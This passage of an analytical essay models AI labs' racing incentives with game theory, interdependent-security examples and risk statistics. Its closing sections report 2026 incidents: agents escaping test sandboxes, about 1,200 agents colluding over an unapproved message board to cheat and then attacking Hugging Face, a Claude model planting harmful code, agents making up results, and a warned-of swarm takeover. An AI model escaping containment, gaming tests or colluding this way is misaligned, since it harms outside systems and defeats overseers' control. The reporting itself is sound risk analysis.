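If Gan removes the externality first, the race still has a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. Removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 27 points, so the contest explains only 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the damage behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large, including the gain from better odds of winning. Averaged over the two orders, the contest explains 65 percent. In the lower case, it explains 69 percent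 if he removes it first and 20 percent if he removes it second, for an average of 44 percent.

The size of the contest also depends partly on how Gan set up the calculation. Impatience and the externality explain only a small part of the assumed racing speed, and he attributes the rest to the prize. Labs might also race for reasons the model leaves out, such as fear of China or a belief that they are safer than their rivals, and the calculation would attribute the effects of these motives to the contest.

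Adding labs also raises the probability of catastrophe. With two labs, research takes up 11 percent of computing power and the probability is 53 percent. With four or five, research takes up 95 percent, the most the model permits, and the probability is 81 percent. This version of the model divides a fixed total hazard among the labs, so the whole increase comes from their behavior. When Gan instead gives each lab its own fixed hazard, adding a lab does not always make labs race harder, but the total risk still rises with each addition from one lab to five.

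### One careful lab

If one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the level set by the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. If the lab cuts its research only to 10 percent, the probability falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three labs make the same cut. How rivals respond depends on the size of the prize, and in other games one lab's caution can make its rivals either more or less careful.

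Restraint reduces the risk in this model, but in the model of Armstrong and his coauthors it can raise the risk by letting a more reckless team win. The models differ in where the catastrophe can come from. If only the first powerful system is dangerous, a careful lab that falls behind affects the outcome only by changing who wins. If every lab's research is dangerous while it is under way, a lab that slows down reduces the danger even if it loses the race.

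### Publishing everything

Gan finds that labs would voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule if each immediately published all its capability findings. Every lab would then work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead, and speed would no longer improve a lab's odds of winning the prize. Any lab's research would also bring the finish forward equally for all of them, so the benefit of haste to one lab would shrink to a third, just as its share of the risk had. Each lab would therefore weigh benefit against risk in the same proportion as under the common rule.

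Gan's result seems to contradict the finding that public information makes a race more dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and his coauthors, two equally capable teams with full information take no precautions, since either could win by being slightly less careful. But those teams learn only how strong their rivals are, and each can still pull ahead, whereas a lab in Gan's model gives away the results of its extra work. Publishing test scores without the methods behind them would fit Armstrong's model better.

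Gan lists three ways in which real publication falls short of this ideal: labs may publish late, which gives them a head start, they may keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. He also takes the danger to be AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend, which leaves out misuse. Full publication would help people who want to cause harm as much as it helped other labs, so it could slow the race between labs while bringing the world closer to a Type-1 vulnerability.

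### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord calls for four layers of oversight at each company: internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. It is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

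Gan concludes that audits would not slow the race, because each lab would remain free to choose its research share and would gain as much from speeding up as before. Audits could still lower the risk by getting labs to do more safety work. He estimates that if every lab spent 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, racing labs would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4 percent.

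Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If it became 25 percent more productive, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent if the labs kept their old speed, but they would speed up and it would end at 66 percent. Making the accord's four layers legally binding would not change this, because each lab would still choose its own speed.

Gan's model largely leaves out the accord's most direct purpose. An auditor who finds a dangerous AI model and persuades the company to hold it back would reduce the risk in a way that neither a larger safety budget nor a common speed limit represents. Gan does not model how well the monitoring would work. A 21-point reduction would also be worthwhile, even if a speed limit could achieve much more.

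### Where the calibration fails

For some plausible inputs, Gan's method breaks down. He can no longer find a value for the head start that makes three racing labs choose to spend half their computing power on research. This happens when:

- **The full-speed race takes less than about 13 months.** Each month of delay then adds more exposure, so it is worth less. In a nine-month race, a lab whose rivals used 50 percent would do better either to slow almost to nothing or to go as fast as possible.
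- **The full-speed race has less than about a 12 percent chance of catastrophe.** A month's delay then removes so little hazard that impatience and the externality alone push the labs beyond 50 percent.
- **A year's pause at the start would leave more than about a 49 percent chance of catastrophe.** Safety research would be less productive than Gan assumes, so delay would achieve less.
- **State hazard, the danger that builds up with time, makes up more than about 79 percent of the total.** Delay then adds nearly as much risk as it removes.

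If Gan keeps the value of a head start fixed and makes safety research half as productive, his search finds no equilibrium in which all three labs choose the same share.

Competition may still be harmful despite these failures. With the head start at its original value, labs in a nine-month or twelve-month race use 95 percent of their computing power for research. Gan also fixes each lab's research share for the whole race, whereas the leading firm in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, can race ahead and then pause until safety research or its rival catches up.

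Some of the limits are close to what forecasters expect. Gan cites median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for this stage of AI development, a range that includes the 13-month limit. The 5 to 10 percent medians from surveys of AI researchers are below the 12 percent limit, although the surveys cover a different event and period. If those medians were applied to the race anyway, Gan's explanation would not need the prize, because impatience and indifference to the other labs' losses would be enough to make labs race that fast.

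## How one lab's caution depends on the caution of others

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. Careless rivals reduce the benefit of a lab's caution when probability accumulates, but can increase it when damage accumulates.

### What a cut in risk achieves

Suppose a lab has a probability p of causing a catastrophe over some period, and Q is the chance that every other lab gets through the period without causing one. If the labs' failures are independent, the total probability of catastrophe is

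P = 1 − (1 − p)Q

If the lab lowers its own risk p by δ, the total risk falls by δ × Q, where Q is the chance that the other labs avoid catastrophe. If it cuts p from 5 to 1 percent and Q is 95 percent, the total falls by 3.8 percentage points. If Q is only 25 percent, the total falls by 1 point, because in three cases out of four another lab would cause the catastrophe anyway.

Shared flaws further reduce the effect of one lab's caution. If all the risk came from one flaw that every lab's systems had, a lab that fixed only its own systems would not lower the total risk. To do that, it would have to persuade the others to use the fix.

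How a lab pays for caution determines whether careless rivals give it less reason to be careful. Suppose its business is worth 100 if there is no catastrophe, and cutting its own risk of causing one from 5 to 1 percent costs 3 in advance, for safety staff and testing. The cut is worth 3.8 to the lab if its rivals are careful, which is more than it costs, but only 1 if they are careless, in which case the lab does better to save its money.

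Now suppose caution costs nothing in advance but reduces the value of the lab's business from 100 to 97. A 99 percent chance of keeping 97 is better than a 95 percent chance of keeping 100. The rivals' chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplies both values equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. Careless rivals therefore discourage precautions that a lab must pay for whatever happens, and have less effect on precautions that it pays for out of later profits.

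With emissions, by contrast, a cut prevents the same amount of harm whatever others emit, if each ton does the same harm. If harm grows faster than emissions, a cut prevents more harm when others emit more. For example, if harm equals the square of total emissions, an emitter that cuts its emissions from 1 to 0 prevents 21 units of harm when the others emit 10 (121 minus 100), and 101 units when they emit 50.

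| Other actors | Value of a cut, harm proportional to emissions | Value of a cut, harm equal to emissions squared | Value of a 4-point cut in catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 21 | 3.8 points |
| Careless | 1 | 101 | 1 point |

When one country cuts its emissions, further cuts become slightly less urgent for the others, so they may emit a little more. But when one lab becomes safer, its rivals' own precautions become more worthwhile, because the rivals are more likely to survive to enjoy their profits.

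### Bombs in other airlines' baggage

Kunreuther and Heal analyzed this kind of incentive in *Interdependent Security* (2003), before anyone applied it to AI. In their main example, two airlines each decide whether to pay to screen the bags their own passengers check in. Neither screens bags transferred from the other airline. This was normal practice. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started its journey in Malta, and nobody inspected it when it changed planes in Frankfurt and London.

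In the numerical example that Kunreuther and Heal give, an airline that does not screen has a 20 percent chance of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane, and a 10 percent chance of passing one on that destroys the other airline's plane. A lost plane costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. Each airline's expected cost depends on what both do:

| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not screen |
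|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 185 | 285 |
| This airline does not screen | 200 | 280 |

If the other airline screens, screening removes an expected loss of 200 and is worth its price. If the other airline does not, screening is worth only 180, because a transferred bomb has a 10 percent chance of destroying the plane anyway, in which case screening prevents no loss. This follows the δ × Q rule, with δ at 20 percent and Q at 90 percent.

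When screening costs between 180 and 200, there are two equilibria, one in which both airlines screen and one in which neither does. Each airline is 95 better off if both screen. Below 180, each airline would screen whatever the other does, and above 200, neither would screen.

Kunreuther and Heal distinguish this from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. An airline wants to screen if it is confident that the other will. Credible reassurance might therefore be enough to get both to screen, whereas a prisoner's dilemma would require changing the payoffs.

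Adding participants weakens the incentive to take precautions much more in some settings than in others. A bomb can destroy only one plane, so even with very many airlines, screening is worth at least 37 percent of what it would be worth to an airline that faced no risk from others. A computer virus can spread from one machine to damage every other machine in a network, so the incentive to protect one machine approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

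A lab's precautions against an AI catastrophe that no lab would escape help only if no other lab causes one. If every other lab independently has a 5 percent chance of doing so, the precautions keep 90 percent of their value with two other labs, 36 percent with twenty, and less than 1 percent with a hundred.

Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, apply the same reasoning to large companies. The British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 because of positions taken by one trader in its Singapore branch, Nick Leeson. A division that knows another could bankrupt the company has less reason to spend money controlling its own risks, so carelessness can spread.

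### Getting everyone to switch

If careless labs are stuck in the worse of two equilibria, one or a few of them becoming careful can sometimes lead the rest to do the same. Heal and Kunreuther give an example with three airlines. Screening would cost airlines 1 and 2 $85 each, but while nobody screens, it is worth only about $71 to either of them. Airline 3 poses a much larger risk to the others. Once it starts screening, perhaps because of a subsidy or a regulation, screening becomes worth at least $90 to each of airlines 1 and 2, and both adopt it.

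The change can also spread in steps. If airline 2's cost were 97, airline 3's decision would at first lead only airline 1 to screen. Once airlines 1 and 3 were both screening, airline 2 would face no outside risk, so screening would be worth 100 to it and it would screen too.

The same thing can happen with labs. Suppose three labs each have a business worth 100. Labs A and B can each cut their risk from 5 to 1 percent at a cost of 3.3, and lab C can cut its risk from 20 to 2 percent at a cost of 17. If all three are careless, cutting risk is worth 3.04 to A or B and 16.2 to C, so none of them does it, and the total probability of catastrophe is 28 percent. If C becomes careful, cutting risk is worth 3.7 to A and B, so both follow. C's own cut is then worth 17.6, so C stays careful, and the total probability falls to 4 percent. A payment of less than 1 would have been enough to persuade C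 to go first.

If only A became careful, nobody would follow. Heal and Kunreuther prove that when each firm's risk falls equally on all the others, the smallest group that can tip the rest consists of the firms that impose the most risk. They show in a later paper, *Modeling interdependent risks* (2007), that this group is also the cheapest to persuade. An AI catastrophe that would hit every lab fits the equal-risk condition. It would follow that a government hoping to start a chain of restraint should begin with the most dangerous lab, which may not be the one most willing to cooperate.

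Such a group does not always exist. If C's precautions cost 19, C would not take them even if both rivals were perfectly safe. A and B would then face C's 20 percent risk, which would make their own precautions not worth the cost.

One lab's restraint can encourage restraint in others, but its published safety research may lead them to do less research of their own. Heal and Kunreuther also consider firms working on the same problem, where any firm's solution becomes available to all. Suppose two labs could each spend 30 for a 40 percent chance of solving a safety problem, and the solution is worth 100 to each. A lab working alone would do the research, since its expected gain is 40. If its rival is already working on the problem, the expected gain falls to 24, because the rival may solve it anyway, and the lab does better to wait.

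### Two firms that can change speed

Whereas the airlines decide once, the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* choose their speed of development at every moment, from a full stop to a maximum. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or institutional preparation, rises at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both firms face a shared hazard of a disaster that would end all their profits, and the hazard continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

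A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises, and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. If both race at full speed, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger. Racing together therefore raises the growth rate by (1 − g)(α − β), but it also creates the hazard.

The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make endless racing worth the same to the firms as the actual, changing one. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half the maximum speed, the regions are:

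| Effective hazard | Racing by both is an equilibrium | Keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

Below 0.5, the danger is too small to outweigh the extra growth, and a firm would break any agreement to go slowly. The upper limit, (1 − g)α, applies to a firm with a small lead whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the speed of safety until the rival catches up, it avoids all danger for that time, but its profits grow more slowly. The temporary safety outweighs the slower growth only when the effective hazard is above 1.

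Between the limits, the firms can be stuck in a race that both would prefer to leave. In one example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that races from the start gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit. If it instead slows down until its rival catches up, and then races again, it gets 0.3396. Slowing down lowers its payoff by less than 2 percent, but that is enough to keep a profit-maximizing firm racing.

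Patience favors restraint, and so does faster safety progress, because it lets the firms grow faster without danger. But if the leader is already far above the safety threshold, it keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and facing too much danger in the meantime. Restraint that would have held early in the race can therefore fail later.

These results assume that each firm can see how capable the other's systems are, but labs often keep new models internal for some time before releasing them. If capabilities stay hidden for a fixed period before deployment, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that its rival cannot immediately match. Between the two limits, restraint then survives only if the hidden period is short enough. An agreement can withstand a longer hidden period when racing is more dangerous. With a discount rate of 3, the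 other values above, and a hazard that stays constant above the safety threshold, the longest tolerable period is about 0.09 units of time for a hazard of 0.6, 0.35 for 0.8 and 0.87 for 0.95.

The units have no real-world scale, so a regulator cannot use these figures to decide how many months of secrecy are too many. The figures do support the argument for having outside evaluators work inside the labs and track unreleased models. Public information made the race riskier in the model by Armstrong and his coauthors because teams there gamble only once, whereas the firms in this model can use it to respond when a rival accelerates.

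### Stopping only if the rival stops

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms with this preference would stop.

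In the main model, stopping is permanent and only development is dangerous. If both firms stop, the hazard ends and they keep earning from what they have built. When the hazard is low, each firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. Once the hazard exceeds the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, each firm wants to stop if the other does.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, neither continues past the point where a firm continuing alone would prefer to stop. A firm can stop first at that point because it knows that its rival will also prefer to stop. But this can be later than both firms would like. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25, while the hazard starts at 0.1 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. The firms stop when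 the hazard reaches 0.5, by which time the probability of disaster is 63 percent. If they could commit to stopping together at the best moment for both, they would stop at a hazard of 0.25, with a probability of 31 percent.

Delayed news makes this worse. If a firm stops and its rival doesn't yet know, the firm loses ground while the danger continues. When news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With a constant hazard of 1, a discount rate of 0.1 and the same profit rates, this equilibrium exists when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. With faster news, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so the race continues for a while past the point where stopping together would be best.

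Doubts about the rival's rationality can be more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be irrational and never stop. With the same values and an average delay of two units, the race never ends if each firm thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is rational. Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop together or race forever. Above 17 percent, a firm would be willing to stop first, and the chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as they become more confident that their rivals are rational. It is at most about 4 percent when each firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is rational.

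These thresholds are low because a hazard of 1 makes continuing almost suicidal. If the hazard were 0.55, only slightly more than the gain from progress, a firm would stop first only if it thought its rival was at least about 44 percent likely to be rational.

When trust is low, a modest improvement in monitoring can also backfire, though a large one could help. At about 8 percent trust, rational firms can agree to stop on the same date if news that a rival has stopped takes more than 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. With faster news, each firm is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other stopped, and the agreement fails. Stopping first and relying on the rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.56.

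The results change if the danger persists after both firms stop, for example because the models they have already built remain in use. A firm then compares its gain from progress with the rate at which the hazard is rising, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing hazard. If the hazard is rising by 0.1 per unit of time and the discount rate is 0.1, a firm facing an existing hazard of 0.1 stops unless progress raises its profit at a rate above 0.5. With an existing hazard of 0.4, it continues for any rate above 0.2. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, because a firm that already expects disaster has little future to protect.

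Greater danger thus restrains a lab when stopping, together with the rival's response, would remove the danger, but it makes the lab reckless when the danger would remain whatever the lab did, as in the example where other labs have only a 25 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Greater danger also makes a lab reckless if it believes its rivals will never slow down, even if they would in fact follow its example.

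### Climate cooperation and unknown thresholds

Climate agreements usually face a prisoner's dilemma, since each country pays the full cost of its own cuts and gets only a share of the benefit. A known threshold for catastrophe can change that. If countries are sure that disaster will strike above a certain level of emissions, and all but one have cut enough to bring the total close to that level, the last one has a strong incentive to make the remaining cuts.

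Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Players in groups of ten could each contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing a euro each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each player. In one version, every player lost 15 euros if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips. A fair share of 15 chips cost 6 euros, so a player who expected the others to contribute 135 had an obvious reason to contribute the last 15.

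In another version, the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Above 100, each additional chip lowered the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the player who bought it, plus the 5-cent return. The more expensive chips cost a euro, so no player gained by buying one, though each was worth 2 euros to the group. Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups usually cooperated when they knew the threshold, even if the size of the loss was uncertain, but that cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain.

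An AI race resembles the version with an unknown threshold. Fudenberg and Koh note that their hazard can represent an unknown level of technology at which disaster strikes. No lab can know that its precaution is the last one needed to bring the total to safety, so each precaution lowers the probability of disaster only a little.

Large enough stakes could still make labs cooperate. If the loss in the experiment had been 100 euros, a chip would have been worth 1.05 euros to the player who bought it, and each player would have had a selfish reason to contribute once the group total reached 100. A lab might be in that position if it had two rivals and expected a catastrophe to destroy its whole business. In a race among many labs, each responsible for a small part of the risk, a selfish lab would have much less reason to hold back.

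### Whether one actor's caution matters

Bostrom thinks that greater caution by one actor would do little about a Type-2a vulnerability and nothing about a Type-1 or Type-2b vulnerability. The δ × Q rule is one way to check this.

In a Type-2a AI race, it is sometimes too pessimistic to say that closing one lab does little. Closing one of the three labs in the worked example lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 12 percentage points, though the reduction would be only about 4 points if the other two had a 25 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Even one percentage point matters a great deal when the catastrophe would kill everyone, because a 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

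The rule also leaves out how rivals respond. Restraint by the most dangerous lab could persuade the others to follow, as in the example with labs A, B and C. It could also achieve nothing, or let a more reckless lab win a race in which only the winner's system is dangerous. Bostrom's judgment is most accurate when rivals are already very dangerous and would not respond to another lab's restraint.

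His judgment about Type-2b is nearly right when many actors each add a little probability. In the earlier case of 10,000 companies, closing one lowers the total probability by less than 0.004 percentage points. With accumulated damage, one emitter's cut will rarely decide whether civilization is devastated, but it still prevents the harm those emissions would have done. That harm may be tiny for a driver and considerable for a large country.

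In Type-1, caution by people who would never have attacked anyone has no direct effect. If one of the five teams trying to make a pathogen each year gave up, the chance of at least one success in the first year would fall from 41 to 34 percent. But an appeal for caution is unlikely to persuade such a team to abandon its purpose.

A lab's caution can also reduce the risk from a Type-1 vulnerability if the lab decides not to release a model that would help such teams. How much this helps depends heavily on whether its rivals release equally dangerous models. If there is a 90 percent chance that some other lab will do so, and a lab that had been 50 percent likely to release its own model decides against it, the chance that the teams get such a model falls only from 95 to 90 percent. If the chance of another lab releasing one were only 10 percent, the same decision would lower the teams' chance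 from 55 to 10 percent.

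## What can be observed before a catastrophe has happened

Scientists can measure global warming as it happens. In Bostrom's version of the climate example, temperatures stay steady for a long time and then shoot up, but air samples would still show greenhouse gases building up years in advance. The probability of a catastrophe may rise without any such measurable sign.

In the damage world, where every lab-month does some harm, an observer could find the rate of 1 percent after six months by dividing the damage so far by 18 lab-months. In the world where each lab-month instead carries a risk of catastrophe, the observer has most likely seen no catastrophe by then. The observer would also see none if the risk per lab-month were zero, and would see none 40 percent of the time if it were 5 percent.

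### What a clean record shows

Suppose that labs have made 30 releases without a catastrophe, and that each carried the same unknown risk p. The chance of such a record is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 30 times. If p were 10 percent, the chance would be only about 4 percent. Statisticians often reject values of p that would make the record less than 5 percent likely. After n safe draws, the highest value that remains is the solution to

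(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the upper bound on p is roughly 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. For 30 safe releases, the rule gives an upper bound of 10 percent, and the exact equation gives 9.5 percent.

| True risk per release | Chance of 30 safe releases | Chance of 300 safe releases |
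|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | Almost 0% |
| 5% | 21% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 74% |

Thirty releases without a catastrophe are good evidence against a very high risk per release, but poor evidence for telling lower risks apart. Someone who initially thought that risks of 1 percent and 0.1 percent per release were equally likely would still give the 1 percent risk a 43 percent probability after those 30 releases. Yet the chance of at least one catastrophe in 30 releases is 26 percent if the risk is 1 percent per release, and 3 percent if it is 0.1 percent.

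Bringing the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe per release down to 1 percent would take about 300 safe releases. Confirming that an aircraft meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours would take three billion flight-hours without one. No manufacturer tests a new aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the failure rate from what they know about the parts.

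The rule also assumes that the draws are independent. If 30 models shared a flaw that caused trouble only under conditions none of them had yet encountered, their safe records would provide little more evidence than the record of one model.

### Why a stronger model is not a comparable draw

The rule of three works for a drug because the next patient resembles the patients in the trial, but the next AI model will probably be stronger than all the earlier ones. If 25 of the 30 models were too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever their flaws, only the other five releases are informative, and the upper bound rises to 45 percent. If the next model is the first one strong enough, there is no relevant record.

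In Gan's full-speed race, for example, three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three of 18 months. The labs have about a 70 percent chance of getting through the first 15 months without a catastrophe. If they do, they still face a 65 percent chance of one in the final three. Observers at month 15 would probably have seen no catastrophe, but they could infer almost nothing from that about the months ahead.

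In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea of a fixed risk for another reason. He argues that AI development is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models. He is right that the probability is not fixed, but the formula for accumulated probability allows each draw to have a different probability, so risks that depend on developers' choices still accumulate. His point also makes past safety a weaker guide to future safety, since a record built up by careful developers would not apply to careless ones, or to the same developers in a greater hurry.

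Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four reasons to doubt that the company's models could have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behavior almost everywhere. These are its experience with earlier models, experiments in which its researchers deliberately tried to produce misaligned models, a review of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of those models. The report lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Such a change would most weaken the argument from earlier models, while tests of the new model could still detect it.

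### Whether survivors' records mislead

The record of 30 releases could not include one that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to keep the record. Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that historical records therefore understate the risk of catastrophes that can wipe out the observers. ("Anthropic" here means "relating to observers", not the company.) They were writing about dangers such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

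Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe in the past, which had a probability P of happening. If it did happen, humans would have survived it with probability Q. Among the worlds that still have people in them, the share whose records contain the catastrophe is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50 percent and Q is 10 percent, this share is only 9 percent, and people who estimate the risk from such records would arrive at that figure instead of 50 percent. As Q approaches zero, the share also approaches zero, however likely catastrophes were.

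The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that although people can only observe a record in which they survived, this does not create the kind of selection bias that makes investment funds look good when failed funds drop out of the data. If the probability of catastrophe, P, is 50 percent in one world and 1 percent in another, the chance that people are alive and have a clean record is 50 percent in the first and 99 percent in the second. An astronomer watching safely from another planet would use the same two numbers. A clean record therefore favors the lower risk by about two to one for both the survivors and the astronomer.

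The anthropic shadow returns if survivors ask only how likely a clean record is given that they are alive. That chance is 91 percent under one hypothesis and 99.9 percent under the other, so a clean record hardly favors either. The dispute is therefore about whether people may count their own survival as evidence. One side holds that they may not, because nobody could have observed anything else. The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad supports the other side. If many expert marksmen all miss, the prisoner has good reason to think that they meant to miss, even though she could not have noticed being hit.

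This example strongly supports counting survival as evidence, and so using the rule of three in the ordinary way. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used the same kind of reasoning in *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019). From the roughly 200,000 years that humans have existed, they inferred that the annual chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000, and they judged that survivorship bias was unlikely to change this bound much. Frontier AI has a record of only a few years, so the same reasoning gives a much weaker bound on its risk.

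If the anthropic shadow argument is correct, 30 safe releases would provide even less evidence about the risk of extinction than the rule of three suggests. They would still be evidence about smaller disasters, because most people would survive an event near Bostrom's devastation threshold and could record it.

### How nuclear regulators use near misses

A near miss is an incident that could have led to a catastrophe but did not. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a program that estimates how close each serious incident at a reactor came to damaging the core. Its analysts take the failures that happened as given and use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. The NRC calls an event a precursor if this chance was at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if at least one in a thousand.

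Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside power supply and one of its two backup generators does not start. If the second generator fails one time in 50, and the staff would then fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten, the event had a one-in-500 chance of damaging the core.

Adding up these chances gives an estimate of the accident rate without waiting for an accident. Suppose 1,000 reactor-years produced no core damage, but produced three events that each had a one-in-100 chance of causing it and 20 that each had a one-in-1,000 chance. The sum is 0.05, or about one accident per 20,000 reactor-years. For the same period, the rule of three gives only an upper bound of one accident per 333 reactor-years.

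A near miss helps prevent a catastrophe only if the right people learn from it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misunderstood the problem and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they recovered in time. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that this could happen elsewhere. The warning did not reach the operators of Three Mile Island. When a valve stuck open there in March 1979, they made the same mistake, and about half of the core melted.

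The method needs a good model of the plant, including how often each safeguard fails. Nobody has such a model for AI. Engineers know what must go wrong before a reactor core melts, but researchers disagree about how many steps lie between an AI agent breaking its rules and humans losing control of AI, and about what would stop the process at each step. Unlike a valve, an AI system may also behave differently when it is being tested.

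### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several labs reached real computer systems without authorization. An agent is a model that can carry out a long series of actions by itself. Most of these incidents began in tests of hacking ability that were meant to run in a sandbox, a closed computing environment designed to keep a model from affecting anything outside it.

The largest incident took place in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI by two members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) describes about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes that used an unapproved message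 board to help one another cheat on the test. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this, and about 700 of the agents joined it.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached five customer datasets and that its other customer-facing services were unaffected. The main model involved was an internal OpenAI model running with reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

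Anthropic found four incidents of its own in which the company had told a Claude model that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software into a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. Its researchers later re-ran Mythos 5 from points within the incident with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic then revised its explanation, concluding that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their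 task. It also regretted having made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own words.

Other labs had similar incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a breach by Meta's Muse model in August and three by Google's Gemini in May, which Google disclosed in September after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light |
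|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a real target | January | Anthropic found it in August, while collecting records for METR |
| Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Google disclosed it on September 18 |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 9–13 | Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI noticed unusual activity on July 19 |
| OpenAI agent leaves its sandbox during training | September 20 | OpenAI allegedly detected it within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours |

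The dates of the July attack come from Hugging Face's reconstruction, as IBTimes UK describes it. The dates when the two companies disclosed or noticed the attack come from IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The details of the September episode come from a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed against OpenAI on November 16, and no court has tested them.

The number of known incidents depends on who counts them and how thoroughly they search. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed the January case. A second search of 481 million records found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, by the time METR called for independent investigations of the worst cases, it had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents did things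 their users had not wanted, escaped from tests or made up results. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had publicly reported only 27.

### Evidence of danger or evidence of safety

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. One of the investigators wrote in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get". A more capable group of agents might leave fewer traces or do much more harm before anyone noticed. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents with similar tendencies could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

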